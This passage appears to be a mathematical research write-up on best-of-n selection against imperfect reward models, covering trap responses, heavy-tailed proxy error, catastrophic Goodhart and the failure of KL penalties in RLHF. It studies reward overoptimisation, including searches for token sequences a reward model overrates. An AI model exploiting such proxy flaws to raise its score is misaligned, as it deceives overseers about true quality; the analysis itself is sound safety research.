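The trap example is easy to adapt. Suppose that half of the prompts are easy: 50% of the base policy's responses are good and 5% are traps. The other half are hard: 1% of responses are good and 0.01% are traps. All the remaining responses are poor. Then

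V(n) = 0.95ⁿ − 0.45ⁿ for easy prompts, and

V(n) = 0.9999ⁿ − 0.9899ⁿ for hard prompts.

| n | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0.255 |
| 4 | 0.774 | 0.039 | 0.406 |
| 40 | 0.129 | 0.330 | 0.229 |
| 460 | 0.000 | 0.946 | 0.473 |
| 4,000 | 0.000 | 0.670 | 0.335 |

True reward peaks once for each group, at 4 draws for the easy prompts and 460 for the hard ones. The average across both groups peaks at 4 draws, falls until 40, then rises to a higher peak at 460. The averaged calibration curve allows for this because it changes direction three times. It rises where the good responses to easy prompts begin and falls where the easy traps begin, then rises and falls again nearer the top for the hard prompts.

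Stopping at the first extra draw that doesn't help fails here because it picks 4 draws, where the average is 0.406, and misses the higher peak. A test that ran up to 40 draws would seem to confirm the choice, since true reward keeps falling between 4 and 40 draws. Even the best single pool size, 460 draws, is a poor compromise because it loses all the benefit on the easy prompts. Using 4 draws for easy prompts and 460 for hard ones would give an average of 0.860. Gui and colleagues therefore recommend looking at separate curves for each prompt or group when the averaged curve has more than one peak.

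Averaging over prompts can also hide a fall in true reward. Suppose that Q(u) = u for half of the prompts and Q(u) = (1 − u)/2 for the other half, where the proxy ranks responses backwards. The average Q is 0.25 + 0.25u, which rises with u, so the average V(n) rises with n. For the second half of the prompts, however, each extra draw lowers the expected true reward, from 0.25 at one draw towards zero.

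## How much does the correlation between proxy and true reward settle?

V(n) depends on the whole calibration curve, but people who evaluate reward models seldom have that curve and often have only the correlation ρ between S and R. If R and S are jointly Gaussian, ρ determines the shape of V(n), and any positive ρ rules out a decline. Without that assumption, ρ constrains V(n) much less.

### The Gaussian case

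R and S are jointly Gaussian if S is Gaussian and R is a straight-line function of S plus Gaussian noise that is independent of S. Write R′ and S′ for the two quantities measured in standard deviations from their means. Then, as in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026),

R′ = ρS′ + √(1 − ρ²)·Z,

where Z is a standard Gaussian variable independent of all the scores. Selection uses only the scores, so it can't favour responses with a high Z, and the winner's Z averages zero. The winner's S′ averages m(n), the expected maximum of n standard Gaussian draws. In the original units, with σ_R for the standard deviation of true reward,

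V(n) = μ + ρσ_R·m(n).

This is David's 1973 result for concomitants. Since m(n) rises with every draw, V(n) keeps rising if ρ is positive, stays flat if ρ is zero, and falls from the second draw onwards if ρ is negative. It never peaks at an n above 1.

m(n) is 0.56 at 2 draws, 1.54 at 10, 2.51 at 100 and 3.24 at 1,000. It has no simple exact formula, but *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a fitted approximation, (0.2069·ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, that works from 2 draws to 100 million. For large n, m(n) grows like √(2 ln n). This expression is also an upper bound, but quite a loose one at ordinary pool sizes, giving 3.03 at 100 draws and 3.72 at 1,000. Returns diminish so severely that even ten billion draws bring m(n) only to 6.45, according to the calculations in *Calculating The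 Gaussian Expected Maximum*.

Now take the additive model S = R + ε with independent Gaussian error. Here σ_R = ρσ_S, where σ_S is the standard deviation of the score, so a fraction ρ² of any advantage in score is real. The winner's average overrating is the rest:

(1 − ρ²)σ_S·m(n).

With ρ = 0.5 and σ_R = 1, σ_S is 2 and only a quarter of the apparent gain is real.

| n | Gain in proxy score | Gain in true reward | Overrating |
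|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 3.53 | 0.88 | 2.65 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 1.25 | 3.76 |
| 1,000 | 6.48 | 1.62 | 4.86 |

The proxy overrates the selected sample by an amount that grows without limit as n increases, but each extra draw still raises the expected true reward. The gap at 16 draws, between an expected proxy reward of 3.53 and an expected true reward of 0.88, therefore doesn't mean that true reward has declined.

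### What a weaker correlation costs

In the Gaussian model, a proxy with ρ = 0.5 achieves half the gain of a perfect proxy at the same n. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* calculates how many candidates an imperfect proxy needs to make up the difference. To match a perfect proxy with N candidates, it needs N′ candidates, where ρ√(2 ln N′) = √(2 ln N). Solving gives N′ = N^(1/ρ²), so a proxy with ρ = 0.5 needs N⁴ candidates.

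That rule relies on the loose √(2 ln n) approximation and greatly overestimates the draws needed for small pools. Under the rule, a proxy with ρ = 0.5 needs 10,000 draws to match a perfect proxy with 10, but using m(n) itself gives about 570. Matching a perfect proxy with 100 draws still takes about two million, compared with 100 million under the rule.

The correlation isn't a property of the proxy alone, because it also depends on how much the base policy's responses differ in quality. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), which uses a verifier to choose among sampled actions, writes the Gaussian gain as

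σ_R² / √(σ_R² + σ_ε²) · m(n),

where σ_ε is the standard deviation of the error. Hold σ_ε at 1. Raising σ_R from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the gain by 3.2, while raising it from 4 to 8 only about doubles it. So the same reward model, equally noisy everywhere, will look well correlated on prompts where responses vary a lot and poorly correlated where they are all much alike. A correlation measured on one base policy may not carry over to another.

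### Which parts of the Gaussian assumption matter

Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the proxy scores, so the scores don't have to be Gaussian. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* extends its result to any proxy that becomes jointly Gaussian with a suitably transformed R after a strictly increasing transformation.

The ordinary correlation can change even when V(n) does not. Suppose standard Gaussian scores have a correlation of 0.9 with R. Replacing each score S′ by e^(2S′) leaves the order of the responses, and therefore V(n), unchanged, but the correlation falls to 0.25 because a few enormous scores dominate the calculation. A rank correlation would avoid this particular problem because it uses only the order.

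True reward needn't be Gaussian either, if the concern is only whether V(n) can fall. Gui and colleagues show that when the error is Gaussian and independent of R, the average true reward at score s rises with s at the rate

Var(R | S = s) / σ_ε².

Variance can't be negative, so Q never falls, whatever the distribution of R. For right-or-wrong answers, the variance shrinks as the share of correct answers at that score approaches 100%, so the gains get smaller.

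The size of the gain does change when the Gaussian assumption fails. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compared the measured quality of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts with a Gaussian distribution and found systematic departures, particularly in the tails. Large pools select from the tails, so a formula that multiplies σ_R by m(n) is least trustworthy for them. In a synthetic test in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, a proxy with a measured correlation of about 0.50 achieved about 0.32 of a perfect proxy's value at 4,096 draws, whereas the Gaussian formula predicts 0.50. The paper attributes the shortfall to exploitable structure in the proxy beyond Gaussian noise and warns that the formula's predictions can be too high or too low.

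It also isn't enough for R and S each to look Gaussian. Let S be standard Gaussian, and let R = S, except that R = −S when S is more than three standard deviations from zero. R is still exactly Gaussian, because this swaps two equally likely tails, so histograms of R and S would show nothing unusual. The correlation is 0.94, but the 0.13% of responses with the highest scores have the lowest true rewards. At 1,000 draws, the expected true reward is about −1.8, against a base mean of zero.

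### Why the tails come apart without a decline

Lewis (2014), in *Why the tails come apart*, pointed out that the most extreme cases on one measure are seldom the most extreme on another, even when the two measures correlate well. For example, the tennis players with the fastest serves are good but not the best. A scatter plot of two correlated quantities fills a tilted ellipse, whose rightmost point isn't its highest.

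Part of the reason is that people with high scores far outnumber those with the very highest. Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are independent. In the example in *Why the tails come apart*, if 10 people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, around 500 are three above. The group of 10 is richer on average, but the group of 500 has many more chances to include someone who is also exceptionally conscientious, so it probably includes the richest person.

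In best-of-n selection, the top-scoring response is usually not the best in the pool. Under the Gaussian model, a perfect proxy would gain σ_R·m(n) and the actual proxy gains ρ times that, so the shortfall, (1 − ρ)σ_R·m(n), widens as n grows. True reward does not decline, however, because the winner of a larger pool still has a higher true reward on average than the winner of a smaller one. With a correlation of 0.5, a response four standard deviations above average by score is on average two above by true reward, while a response three above by score averages only 1.5. (Lewis calls the 0.5 an R-square, but in his geometry it is the correlation.) Lewis correctly concludes that the top-rated option remains the best bet.

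A much older theorem, from Sibuya's (1960) *Bivariate extreme statistics, I*, sounds worse. As de Carvalho and Ramos (2012) explain in their survey, *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II*, Sibuya found that jointly Gaussian variables with any correlation below 1 are asymptotically independent. This means that when one exceeds a high threshold, the chance that the other exceeds it too falls to zero as the threshold rises. Engelke, Kabluchko and Schlather (2012) describe the exception, in which the correlation approaches 1 fast enough as the sample grows.

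With ρ = 0.5 the numbers are as follows.

| Band | Chance that a response in this band by score is also in it by true reward | Same chance if S and R were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 67% | 50% |
| Top 10% | 32% | 10% |
| Top 1% | 13% | 1% |
| Top 0.1% | 5% | 0.1% |

As the threshold rises, the chance that a sample with a top proxy score also has a top true reward falls to zero, as Sibuya showed. It falls much more slowly than it would if the two were unrelated, so the advantage over chance grows, from 3 times in the top tenth to over 50 times in the top thousandth. De Carvalho and Ramos describe a second measure of dependence for cases where this chance tends to zero. In the Gaussian case, this second measure tends to ρ as the threshold rises.

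The name "asymptotically independent" can therefore mislead, because an extreme score is still informative about true reward. At a score of s standard deviations, true reward has a Gaussian distribution with mean ρs. Sibuya's theorem concerns the chance that true reward also exceeds s, and this chance falls to zero because s grows faster than ρs. But the mean still rises with s, and V(n) depends on the mean.

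The pattern is the same for ranks. With ρ = 0.5, the response selected from 16 draws is on average at about the 74th percentile of the base policy's responses by true reward, and the one selected from 1,000 is at about the 89th. David, O'Connell and Yang (1977), in *Distribution and Expected Value of the Rank of a Concomitant*, tabulated a closely related quantity for Gaussian pairs, the expected rank of an item on one variable given its rank on the other.

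### The same number with opposite outcomes

Outside the Gaussian model, best-of-n selection can fail completely as n grows, even when the proxy and true reward are highly correlated. In the trap example, the correlation between S and R is about 0.98, yet V(n) still tends to 0. A Gaussian proxy with that correlation would achieve 98% of a perfect proxy's gain at every n, but the trap proxy achieves only about 30% at 1,000 draws (0.268 out of a possible 0.9).

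The reverse is possible as well. Suppose that half of the responses are good but get a score of 0, 49% are bad and get a score of 1, and the remaining 1% are good and get a score of 2. The correlation is −0.92, about as bad as a proxy can be. The expected true reward is

V(n) = 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

The success rate drops from 0.51 at one draw to 0.07 at six, passes 0.51 again at 71 draws, and tends to 1. Judged by its correlation alone, this proxy looks unusable, yet best-of-1,000 with it almost never fails. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves a related result for sequential decisions. However small the positive correlation, there is some decision problem in which maximising the paper's correlation-based lower bound on true reward produces a policy that is optimal under the true reward.

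Correlation does guarantee something when the pool is small. The guarantee in *Correlated Proxies* combines a minimum correlation with a cap on the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting point. For best-of-n selection this divergence, χ², is the variance of the weight n·uⁿ⁻¹, which comes to

χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

That is roughly n/2, so it grows far faster than the KL divergence, which grows like log n.

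The same ingredients give a worst case for best-of-n. Put the scores on a Gaussian scale, so that the winner's average score is m(n) standard deviations above the mean, and let ρ be the correlation of true reward with these rescaled scores. Split true reward into a part proportional to the score and a part uncorrelated with it. The proportional part contributes a gain of ρ·m(n). The uncorrelated part can do harm, and it does the most harm if it is lowest exactly where selection adds weight that a straight line in the score doesn't capture. The gain in true reward, in standard deviations, is therefore at least

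ρ·m(n) − √(1 − ρ²)·√(χ² − m(n)²).

With ρ = 0.5 this is positive up to 5 draws and negative at 6. With ρ = 0.98 it stays positive up to about 450 draws. Up to those pool sizes, best-of-n beats a random draw on average, whatever the errors look like. For larger pools, some true reward with the same correlation makes best-of-n worse than a random draw. The worst case is rather contrived, but the trap example shows that best-of-n can also fail this way in simple cases.

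### Flaws at the top stay invisible until n nears 1/δ

The correlation misses the traps because it gives every response equal weight, while selection gives the top ranks a weight that grows with n. The earlier bound on defects in the top ranks makes this precise. For two calibration curves that differ only in the top fraction δ of ranks, it limits the gap in V(n) to 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of true reward, r_max − r_min. Since (1 − δ)ⁿ is never less than 1 − nδ,

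|V(n) − V′(n)| ≤ (r_max − r_min)·nδ.

Gui and colleagues call this the invisible-tails lemma. The flaw has little effect while n is much smaller than 1/δ, but once n is several times 1/δ, almost every winner comes from the flawed ranks.

The bound the lemma relies on can't be improved. In the trap example, V(n) is 0.999ⁿ − 0.899ⁿ. If the top 0.1% of ranks held good responses instead of traps, it would be 1 − 0.899ⁿ. The traps therefore lower V(n) by 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is exactly the bound.

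Testing at small n can't rule out failure at large n. Gui and colleagues prove that for any pool size K and any tolerance, one can alter the top of Q so that V(n) changes by less than the tolerance at every n up to K but eventually returns to the base mean. For example, if one response in 25,600 is a trap, the correlation between S and R rises to 0.999. V(n) peaks at 0.997 at 75 draws and is still 0.990 at 256, a drop that few experiments could detect. By 25,600 draws it has fallen to 0.37.

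How much this matters depends on the pool sizes people plan to use. If nobody will draw more than 64 responses, a flaw in the top 0.004% has little effect. It becomes dangerous when someone validates a proxy at 64 draws and extrapolates the rising curve to 10,000.

### What correlation does control

According to Gui and colleagues, the type of error determines whether V(n) has a peak, and the correlation determines where the peak appears. The examples so far all fit the first claim. With independent Gaussian error, V(n) has no peak at any positive correlation, and with traps that outrank every good response, V(n) eventually declines, however rare the traps are.

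The paper's own worked example qualifies the second half. Its answers are either right or wrong, half of them right, with errors added from a Student-t distribution, a bell-shaped distribution whose tails get heavier as its parameter ν gets smaller. The paper computes exactly where true reward peaks for two noise scales, one three times the other. With ν = 3, the correlations are about 0.28 and 0.10, and the peak is at 11 draws in both cases. With ν = 5, the peak is at 22 to 24 draws. With ν = 1, the variance is infinite, so the correlation is undefined, and the peak is at 5 draws.

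The peak hardly moves because the noise is wide compared with the range of true reward. In that case, the calibration curve turns down at a score about √ν noise scales above the typical one. Tripling the noise triples that distance, but the same share of responses lies beyond the turning point, and V(n) depends on shares rather than scores. The extra noise mainly changes the height of the peak.

A higher correlation can also move the point where true reward starts to decline, as happened when the traps became ten times rarer. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 shifted the decline in the heavy-tailed case and made it smaller, but did not remove it.

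## What happens when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed?

If the proxy's errors are independent of quality, their tail determines whether V(n) has a peak, which a correlation alone cannot determine. Suppose S = R + ε, where ε is independent of R and R is bounded, as it is for correctness or a rating from 1 to 10.

### Two ways to reach a high score

Suppose answers are either right (R = 1) or wrong (R = 0), and 10% of the base policy's answers are right. A response that scores 10 is either a right answer with an error of 9 or a wrong answer with an error of 10. Both require a huge error, so the chance that the response is right depends on how much rarer an error of 10 is than an error of 9.

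With Gaussian error of standard deviation 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10. With Laplace error of scale 0.5, it is 7.4 times as likely, and with Student-t error with 3 degrees of freedom, only 1.5 times. Before seeing the score, the odds that the answer is right were 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by these ratios gives a probability that the answer is right of 0.999 with Gaussian error, 0.45 with Laplace error and 0.14 with Student-t error.

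To do this for any score, let ψ(t) be the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls at t. If G(s) is the probability that a response with score s is right, Gui and colleagues show that

ln[G(s)/(1 − G(s))] = ln[μ/(1 − μ)] + ∫ψ(t) dt, with t running from s − 1 to s.

G is the calibration curve with scores in place of ranks, so Q falls exactly where G does. For the three errors above, it looks like this:

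| Score | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| 2.3 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

Under Student-t error, a response that scores 2.3 has the best chance of being right, about 0.26. A response that scores 50 is hardly more likely to be right than a random draw, because errors of 49 and 50 are almost equally common.

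### Where true reward ends up

Gui and colleagues prove that for any bounded R, the limit of V(n) depends on the error only through λ, the value that ψ(t) approaches as t grows. At extreme scores, a response with true reward r has its original probability multiplied by a factor proportional to e^(λr). The average true reward there is

m(λ) = E[R·e^(λR)] / E[e^(λR)].

This equals μ when λ is 0 and rises towards the maximum reward as λ grows.

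| Error | ψ(t) for large t | Limit of V(n) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation σ | t/σ², grows without limit | The maximum reward |
| Laplace, scale b | 1/b | A plateau, m(1/b), between μ and the maximum |
| Student-t, ν degrees of freedom | About (ν + 1)/t, shrinks to 0 | μ |
| Pareto or log-normal | Shrinks to 0 | μ |

The limit of V(n) depends on whether the error's tail is lighter or heavier than exponential. If the error density is proportional to e^(−|t|^β), V(n) tends to the maximum for β above 1 and to μ for β below 1. The boundary, β = 1, is the Laplace distribution.

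With Laplace error, the scale of the error sets the height of the plateau. In the example with 10% right answers, the plateau is 0.86 at scale 0.25, 0.45 at scale 0.5 and 0.15 at scale 2. With Gaussian error, a larger scale only delays the approach to the maximum. With Student-t error, V(n) returns to μ even if the scale is small.

Averaging G over the winner's score gives V(n) for the same three errors:

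| n | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.14 |

The three error distributions have different spreads, so the gaps at 10 draws reflect the noise level as well as the tail. The Student-t column peaks at 0.225 at about 17 draws, then loses most of its gain by 1,000 draws.

But it can't fall below 0.10. Given the runner-up's score t, the winner is a random response from among those that score above t. If its error is x, its true reward must exceed t − x, and because R is independent of the error, imposing this minimum can't lower R's average. An independent error can cancel the whole benefit of selection, but however heavy its tail, the error can't make best-of-n worse on average than a single random draw. V(n) fell below μ in the trap example because the large errors there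 affected only bad responses.

### How fast each limit arrives

**Student-t error.** The largest of n errors grows like n^(1/ν). At a score that large, ψ is about (ν + 1) divided by the score, so the score carries little information about R. Gui and colleagues show that for large n

V(n) − μ ≈ (ν + 1) · Γ(1 + 1/ν) · Var(R) / sₙ,

where sₙ is the size that an error exceeds with probability 1/n, and Γ is the gamma function, whose value here is between 0.88 and 1 for ν of at least 1. The remaining gain therefore shrinks like n^(−1/ν). With ν = 3, drawing eight times as many samples halves it. With ν = 30, halving it takes about a billion times as many. For ν = 3 and a base mean of one half, the exact gain was 0.81 of the formula's value at 100 draws, 0.95 at 1,000 and 0.998 at 100,000.

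With Laplace error, G is exactly flat above the maximum reward. Only cases where every draw scores below that point separate V(n) from the plateau, so the gap shrinks geometrically with n. In the example, a draw scores below 1 with probability 0.889, so at 100 draws the gap is under one in 100,000, and further samples add almost nothing but do no harm.

**Gaussian error.** For right-or-wrong answers, the chance that the winner is wrong shrinks roughly like

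exp(−√(2 ln n)/σ).

The failure rate falls more slowly than any negative power of n. Squaring it, say from 0.1 to 0.01, requires raising n to about the fourth power. If R is spread evenly up to its maximum, the shortfall is about σ/√(2 ln n), so going from a thousand draws to a million reduces the shortfall by less than a third.

A rare heavy-tailed component is enough to change the limit. Suppose 99.9% of the errors are Gaussian and the rest follow a Student-t distribution. Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) still returns to μ, because nearly all the extreme scores come from the Student-t errors. Like the rare flaws discussed earlier, these errors have little effect in small pools. With 10 draws they can change V(n) by at most 1% of the range of R, so a test at that size would give nearly the same result as the Gaussian case.

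### The exact condition for a calibration curve that never falls

Gaussian and Laplace densities are log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of the density never curves upwards. The Student-t density is not, because its logarithm flattens out in the tails. Gui and colleagues prove that if the error is log-concave, Q never falls, whatever the distribution of R. They also prove that if it is not, Q falls somewhere for some R with only two possible values. The proof assumes that the error's density p is positive and that f = ln p is continuous.

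*Log-concave error is sufficient.*

1. Compare two scores, s and a higher score s + d. Bayes' rule weights each reward r by p(s − r) at the first score and by p(s + d − r) at the second.
2. Moving to the higher score therefore multiplies the weight on r by a factor whose logarithm is f(x + d) − f(x), where x = s − r.
3. If f is concave, this difference never increases as x increases. A larger r means a smaller x, so the factor never decreases as r increases.
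4. The move to a higher score therefore shifts weight from lower rewards to higher ones, or leaves it where it was. The average reward can't fall.

*Log-concave error is necessary.*

1. Let R be either a or a larger value b. The log-odds of b at score s are a constant plus f(s − b) − f(s − a).
2. Suppose Q never falls for any choice of a and b. Write x = s − b and d = b − a. Then f(x + d) − f(x) never increases with x, for every d above zero.
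3. Comparing its value at x with its value at x + d gives f(x + d) ≥ ½[f(x) + f(x + 2d)].
4. So f at the midpoint of any interval is at least the average of f at its ends. For a continuous function, this means that f is concave.

If Q never falls, neither does V(n), so log-concave independent error rules out a decline at any pool size. Step 4 of the first half also works if we replace R with any increasing function of R, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the scale used to measure quality.

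The first half comes from a theorem that Bradley Efron published in 1965. As Daduna and Szekli (1996) summarise it in *A queueing theoretical proof of increasing property of Polya frequency functions*, the average of an increasing function of several independent log-concave variables rises with their sum. *Log-concavity and strong log-concavity* (2014) proves this as Efron did, by adding one variable at a time.

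Efron's theorem covers functions of both R and ε, and it requires every variable in the sum to be log-concave, which here would include R. For best-of-n, only R matters, so it is enough for the error to be log-concave. For example, if R is 0 or 1 and the Gaussian error has a standard deviation well below 0.5, the average true reward G(s) never falls as the score s rises. But over some range it rises faster than s, so the average error, s − G(s), falls. *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on ℝ²* (2017) gives examples of pairs of variables that have Efron's property without log-concavity or independence.

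Economists reached the second half by asking when good news should raise one's opinion. Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that a higher signal is always better news only if a likelihood-ratio condition holds, according to *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity for any bounded prior* (Chambers and Healy, 2011). For additive errors, that condition is log-concavity of the error distribution. Chambers and Healy showed that for any bounded quality, a suitable error can make a higher signal worse news.

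*Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening* (Heinsalu, 2019) gives a simple error distribution that makes some higher scores indicate lower expected quality, for every quality distribution between 0 and 1. The error is never negative, and its density falls linearly from 1 to 1/3 between 0 and 1, then stays at 1/3 up to 2. In the example with 10% right answers, a response that scores 1 has a 0.25 probability of being right, but one that scores just under 2 has a probability of only 0.10.

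Only right answers can score above 2, so V(n) tends to 1. If the error isn't log-concave, Q must dip for some R, but not necessarily at the highest scores, and a dip at lower scores may never show up in V(n).

### What simulations show at ordinary pool sizes

Gui and colleagues tested the theory in 162 simulated settings. They combined three distributions of true reward (uniform, a fair coin flip and Gaussian), six correlations from 0.5 to 0.95, and nine kinds of error. Six of the errors were Student-t with 2.5 to 30 degrees of freedom, and the other three were Gaussian, Laplace, and proportional to the true reward. Each setting used 20,000 pools of 512 responses. They counted a downturn only if the drop from the peak to 512 draws was statistically clear.

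The uniform reward fits the theory's assumptions, and its 48 settings with independent errors came out as follows:

| Error | Result up to 512 draws |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | Keeps rising at all six correlations |
| Laplace | No downturn; five plateaus and one maximum at the edge of the range |
| Student-t, ν = 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 | Downturn at all six correlations |
| Student-t, ν = 10 | Borderline |
| Student-t, ν = 30 | Keeps rising at all six correlations |

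The last row is consistent with the theory, because V(n) must eventually return to μ for ν = 30 as well. At the n^(−1/ν) rate, 512 draws reduce the remaining gain only to 0.81 of its starting scale, compared with 0.08 for ν = 2.5. Gui and colleagues' rule of thumb puts the peak at a number of draws equal to one divided by the chance that a standard Student-t variable exceeds √ν. This gives about 200 draws for ν = 10, which is why that row is borderline, and several hundred thousand for ν = 30. Someone limited to a few hundred draws can treat an error with 30 degrees of freedom as Gaussian.

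With ν = 2.5, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 draws to 32 and reduced the drop between the peak and 512 draws from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true reward. With ν = 6 and a correlation of 0.95, the peak came at 128 draws and the drop was only 0.018 standard deviations, which would be easy to miss in an experiment with real responses.

### When true reward has no upper limit

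If R is unbounded, a very high score might come from an extraordinary response instead of an extraordinary error. The comparison is now between two tails. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give conditions under which the error wins completely:

- R and ε are independent, and R has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential. This is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed, and means that when the sum of two errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is.
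- The tail of R is lighter than the tail of ε by more than a factor of t. Formally, tᵖ·P(R > t)/P(ε > t) tends to 0 for some p above 1.

Then the average of R among responses that score at least t returns to μ as t grows. Kwa and colleagues state this result for a score threshold, but it also applies to best-of-n because the winner is a random response from those above the runner-up's score. As n grows, that score rises, so V(n) returns to μ.

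The proof splits the responses above a high threshold t into four groups, using a cutoff h that grows much more slowly than t.

1. **R below −h.** Such responses are rare, and they need even larger errors than the others.
2. **R between −h and h.** The error must exceed roughly t. Its tail is so flat there that P(ε > t − r) is almost the same for every r in this range. Passing the threshold therefore tells us almost nothing about R.
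3. **R between h and t − h.** Both R and ε must be fairly large at once, which is far less likely than one huge error.
4. **R above t − h.** The reward alone nearly reaches the threshold, but the tail of R is too light for this to matter.

Almost all of the probability is in the second group, where R keeps its original distribution. The average is therefore μ in the limit.

The opposite theorem requires the error's tail to be lighter than any exponential, meaning that P(ε > t + 1)/P(ε > t) tends to 0 as t grows. If R also has a finite mean and no upper limit, the average true reward of samples whose proxy score exceeds a threshold grows without bound as the threshold rises, however thin the tail of R is. Laplace error doesn't meet the conditions of either theorem. If R is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ_R² and the error is Laplace with scale b, average true reward levels off at μ + σ_R²/b,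 even though R has no upper limit.

### Why relative tails matter

The third condition is needed because heavy-tailed error alone does not cancel the gain. Suppose R and ε are independent and have the same heavy-tailed distribution, with a finite mean. By symmetry, a response with score s has an average true reward of s/2, so V(n) rises without limit as n grows. But only about half of the extreme winners get nearly all of their score from true reward, while the rest get it from error.

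An example with power-law tails shows where the factor of t comes from. Let P(R > t) fall like t^(−a) and P(ε > t) fall like t^(−ν), with a larger than ν so that the error has the heavier tail. A score near t is high because of a large reward, rather than a large error, with probability about t^(−(a−ν)). The reward in those cases is about t, so they add about t^(1−(a−ν)) to the average reward.

If a exceeds ν by more than 1, this contribution vanishes and the theorem applies. If the difference is between 0 and 1, the contribution grows. For example, with a = 3.5 and ν = 3, and ignoring constant factors, about one in 10 responses with a score of 100 is exceptional, and together these add 10 to the average true reward. At a score of 10,000, only one in 100 is exceptional, but together they add 100. The expected true reward therefore keeps rising even though the typical winner becomes more ordinary.

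Gaussian R has a far lighter tail than any Student-t error, so V(n) must eventually return to μ in that pairing. But only 17 of the 54 simulated settings with Gaussian R showed a downturn by 512 draws, compared with 24 for uniform R. A pool of 512 can still contain some excellent responses, which delays the point at which large errors determine which response is selected.

### What heavy tails do to a KL penalty

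Kwa and colleagues were mainly concerned with training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) updates the model to raise its proxy score, usually with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. The penalty is meant to keep the model where the proxy is accurate. They prove that it can't guarantee this if the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. For any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

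If a proxy score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, scores above a million have probability 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that raises their combined probability to one in 100,000 and leaves everything else in proportion increases the average proxy score by about 15. Its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.0003, because it shifts so little probability. Nearly all responses are the same as before, so if true reward R is bounded, its average barely changes. Kwa and colleagues note that such policies are only one family of policies with high proxy scores, and that training may not find them.

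The KL penalty works when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(S/β). Since S = R + ε, this factor is the product of e^(R/β) and e^(ε/β), and because ε is independent of R, the second term doesn't affect the distribution of R. Weakening the penalty therefore always shifts the policy toward higher true reward.

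Best-of-n would need about 10¹³ draws to produce the extreme policy in this example, because it multiplies the probability of any response by at most n. It also keeps the KL divergence below ln n, although Wahi points out that this bound rises with n.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison precise for scores whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants. The expected proxy score from best-of-n then grows no faster than about (ln n)^(1/θ). The paper concludes that best-of-n avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart. This is true of the proxy score, but the bound does not determine whether true reward returns to μ. The condition also excludes Student-t, Pareto and log-normal scores, whose tails are heavier.

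For training, Zhang and colleagues recommend replacing KL with Rényi divergences, which penalise large increases in probability more heavily. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against a small reward model and judged the results with a stronger one. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. Under the KL penalty, the stronger reward model's scores rose and then collapsed. Under the Rényi penalties, they mostly rose and levelled off.

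The same experiment would not change which sample best-of-n selects, because raising scores to a power preserves their order. Kwa and colleagues suggest that training can sometimes avoid the problem by clipping or rescaling a heavy-tailed reward, but a rescaling that preserves order can't help best-of-n.

### Whether reward models have such errors

Heavy-tailed scores are therefore not enough to predict that true reward will decline, because they can also come from a harmless rescaling or from true reward that is itself heavy-tailed. Light-tailed scores are better evidence of light-tailed errors, since a heavy-tailed independent error would normally make the scores heavy-tailed too.

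Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for the Llama texts were close to Gaussian, with a longer tail on the low side. The same was true of the Pythia model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous because of one outlier.

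Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, and Llama would produce it with a probability of about e^(−1340). A policy that used it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, and its KL divergence from Llama would be 13.35. With heavy tails, a policy could gain far more for the same KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues also say that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompt.

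These tests can't rule out a rare heavy-tailed component, because a sample of 16,000 will probably miss a fault that affects one response in 100,000. Gui and colleagues suggest a more direct check using only responses known to be wrong. These all have the same true reward, so if the errors are independent of quality, the spread in their scores is all error. If you plot the logarithm of the share of wrong responses that score above t against t, a curve that keeps getting steeper indicates the Gaussian regime, a straight line indicates the Laplace plateau, and a curve that flattens out indicates a return to μ.

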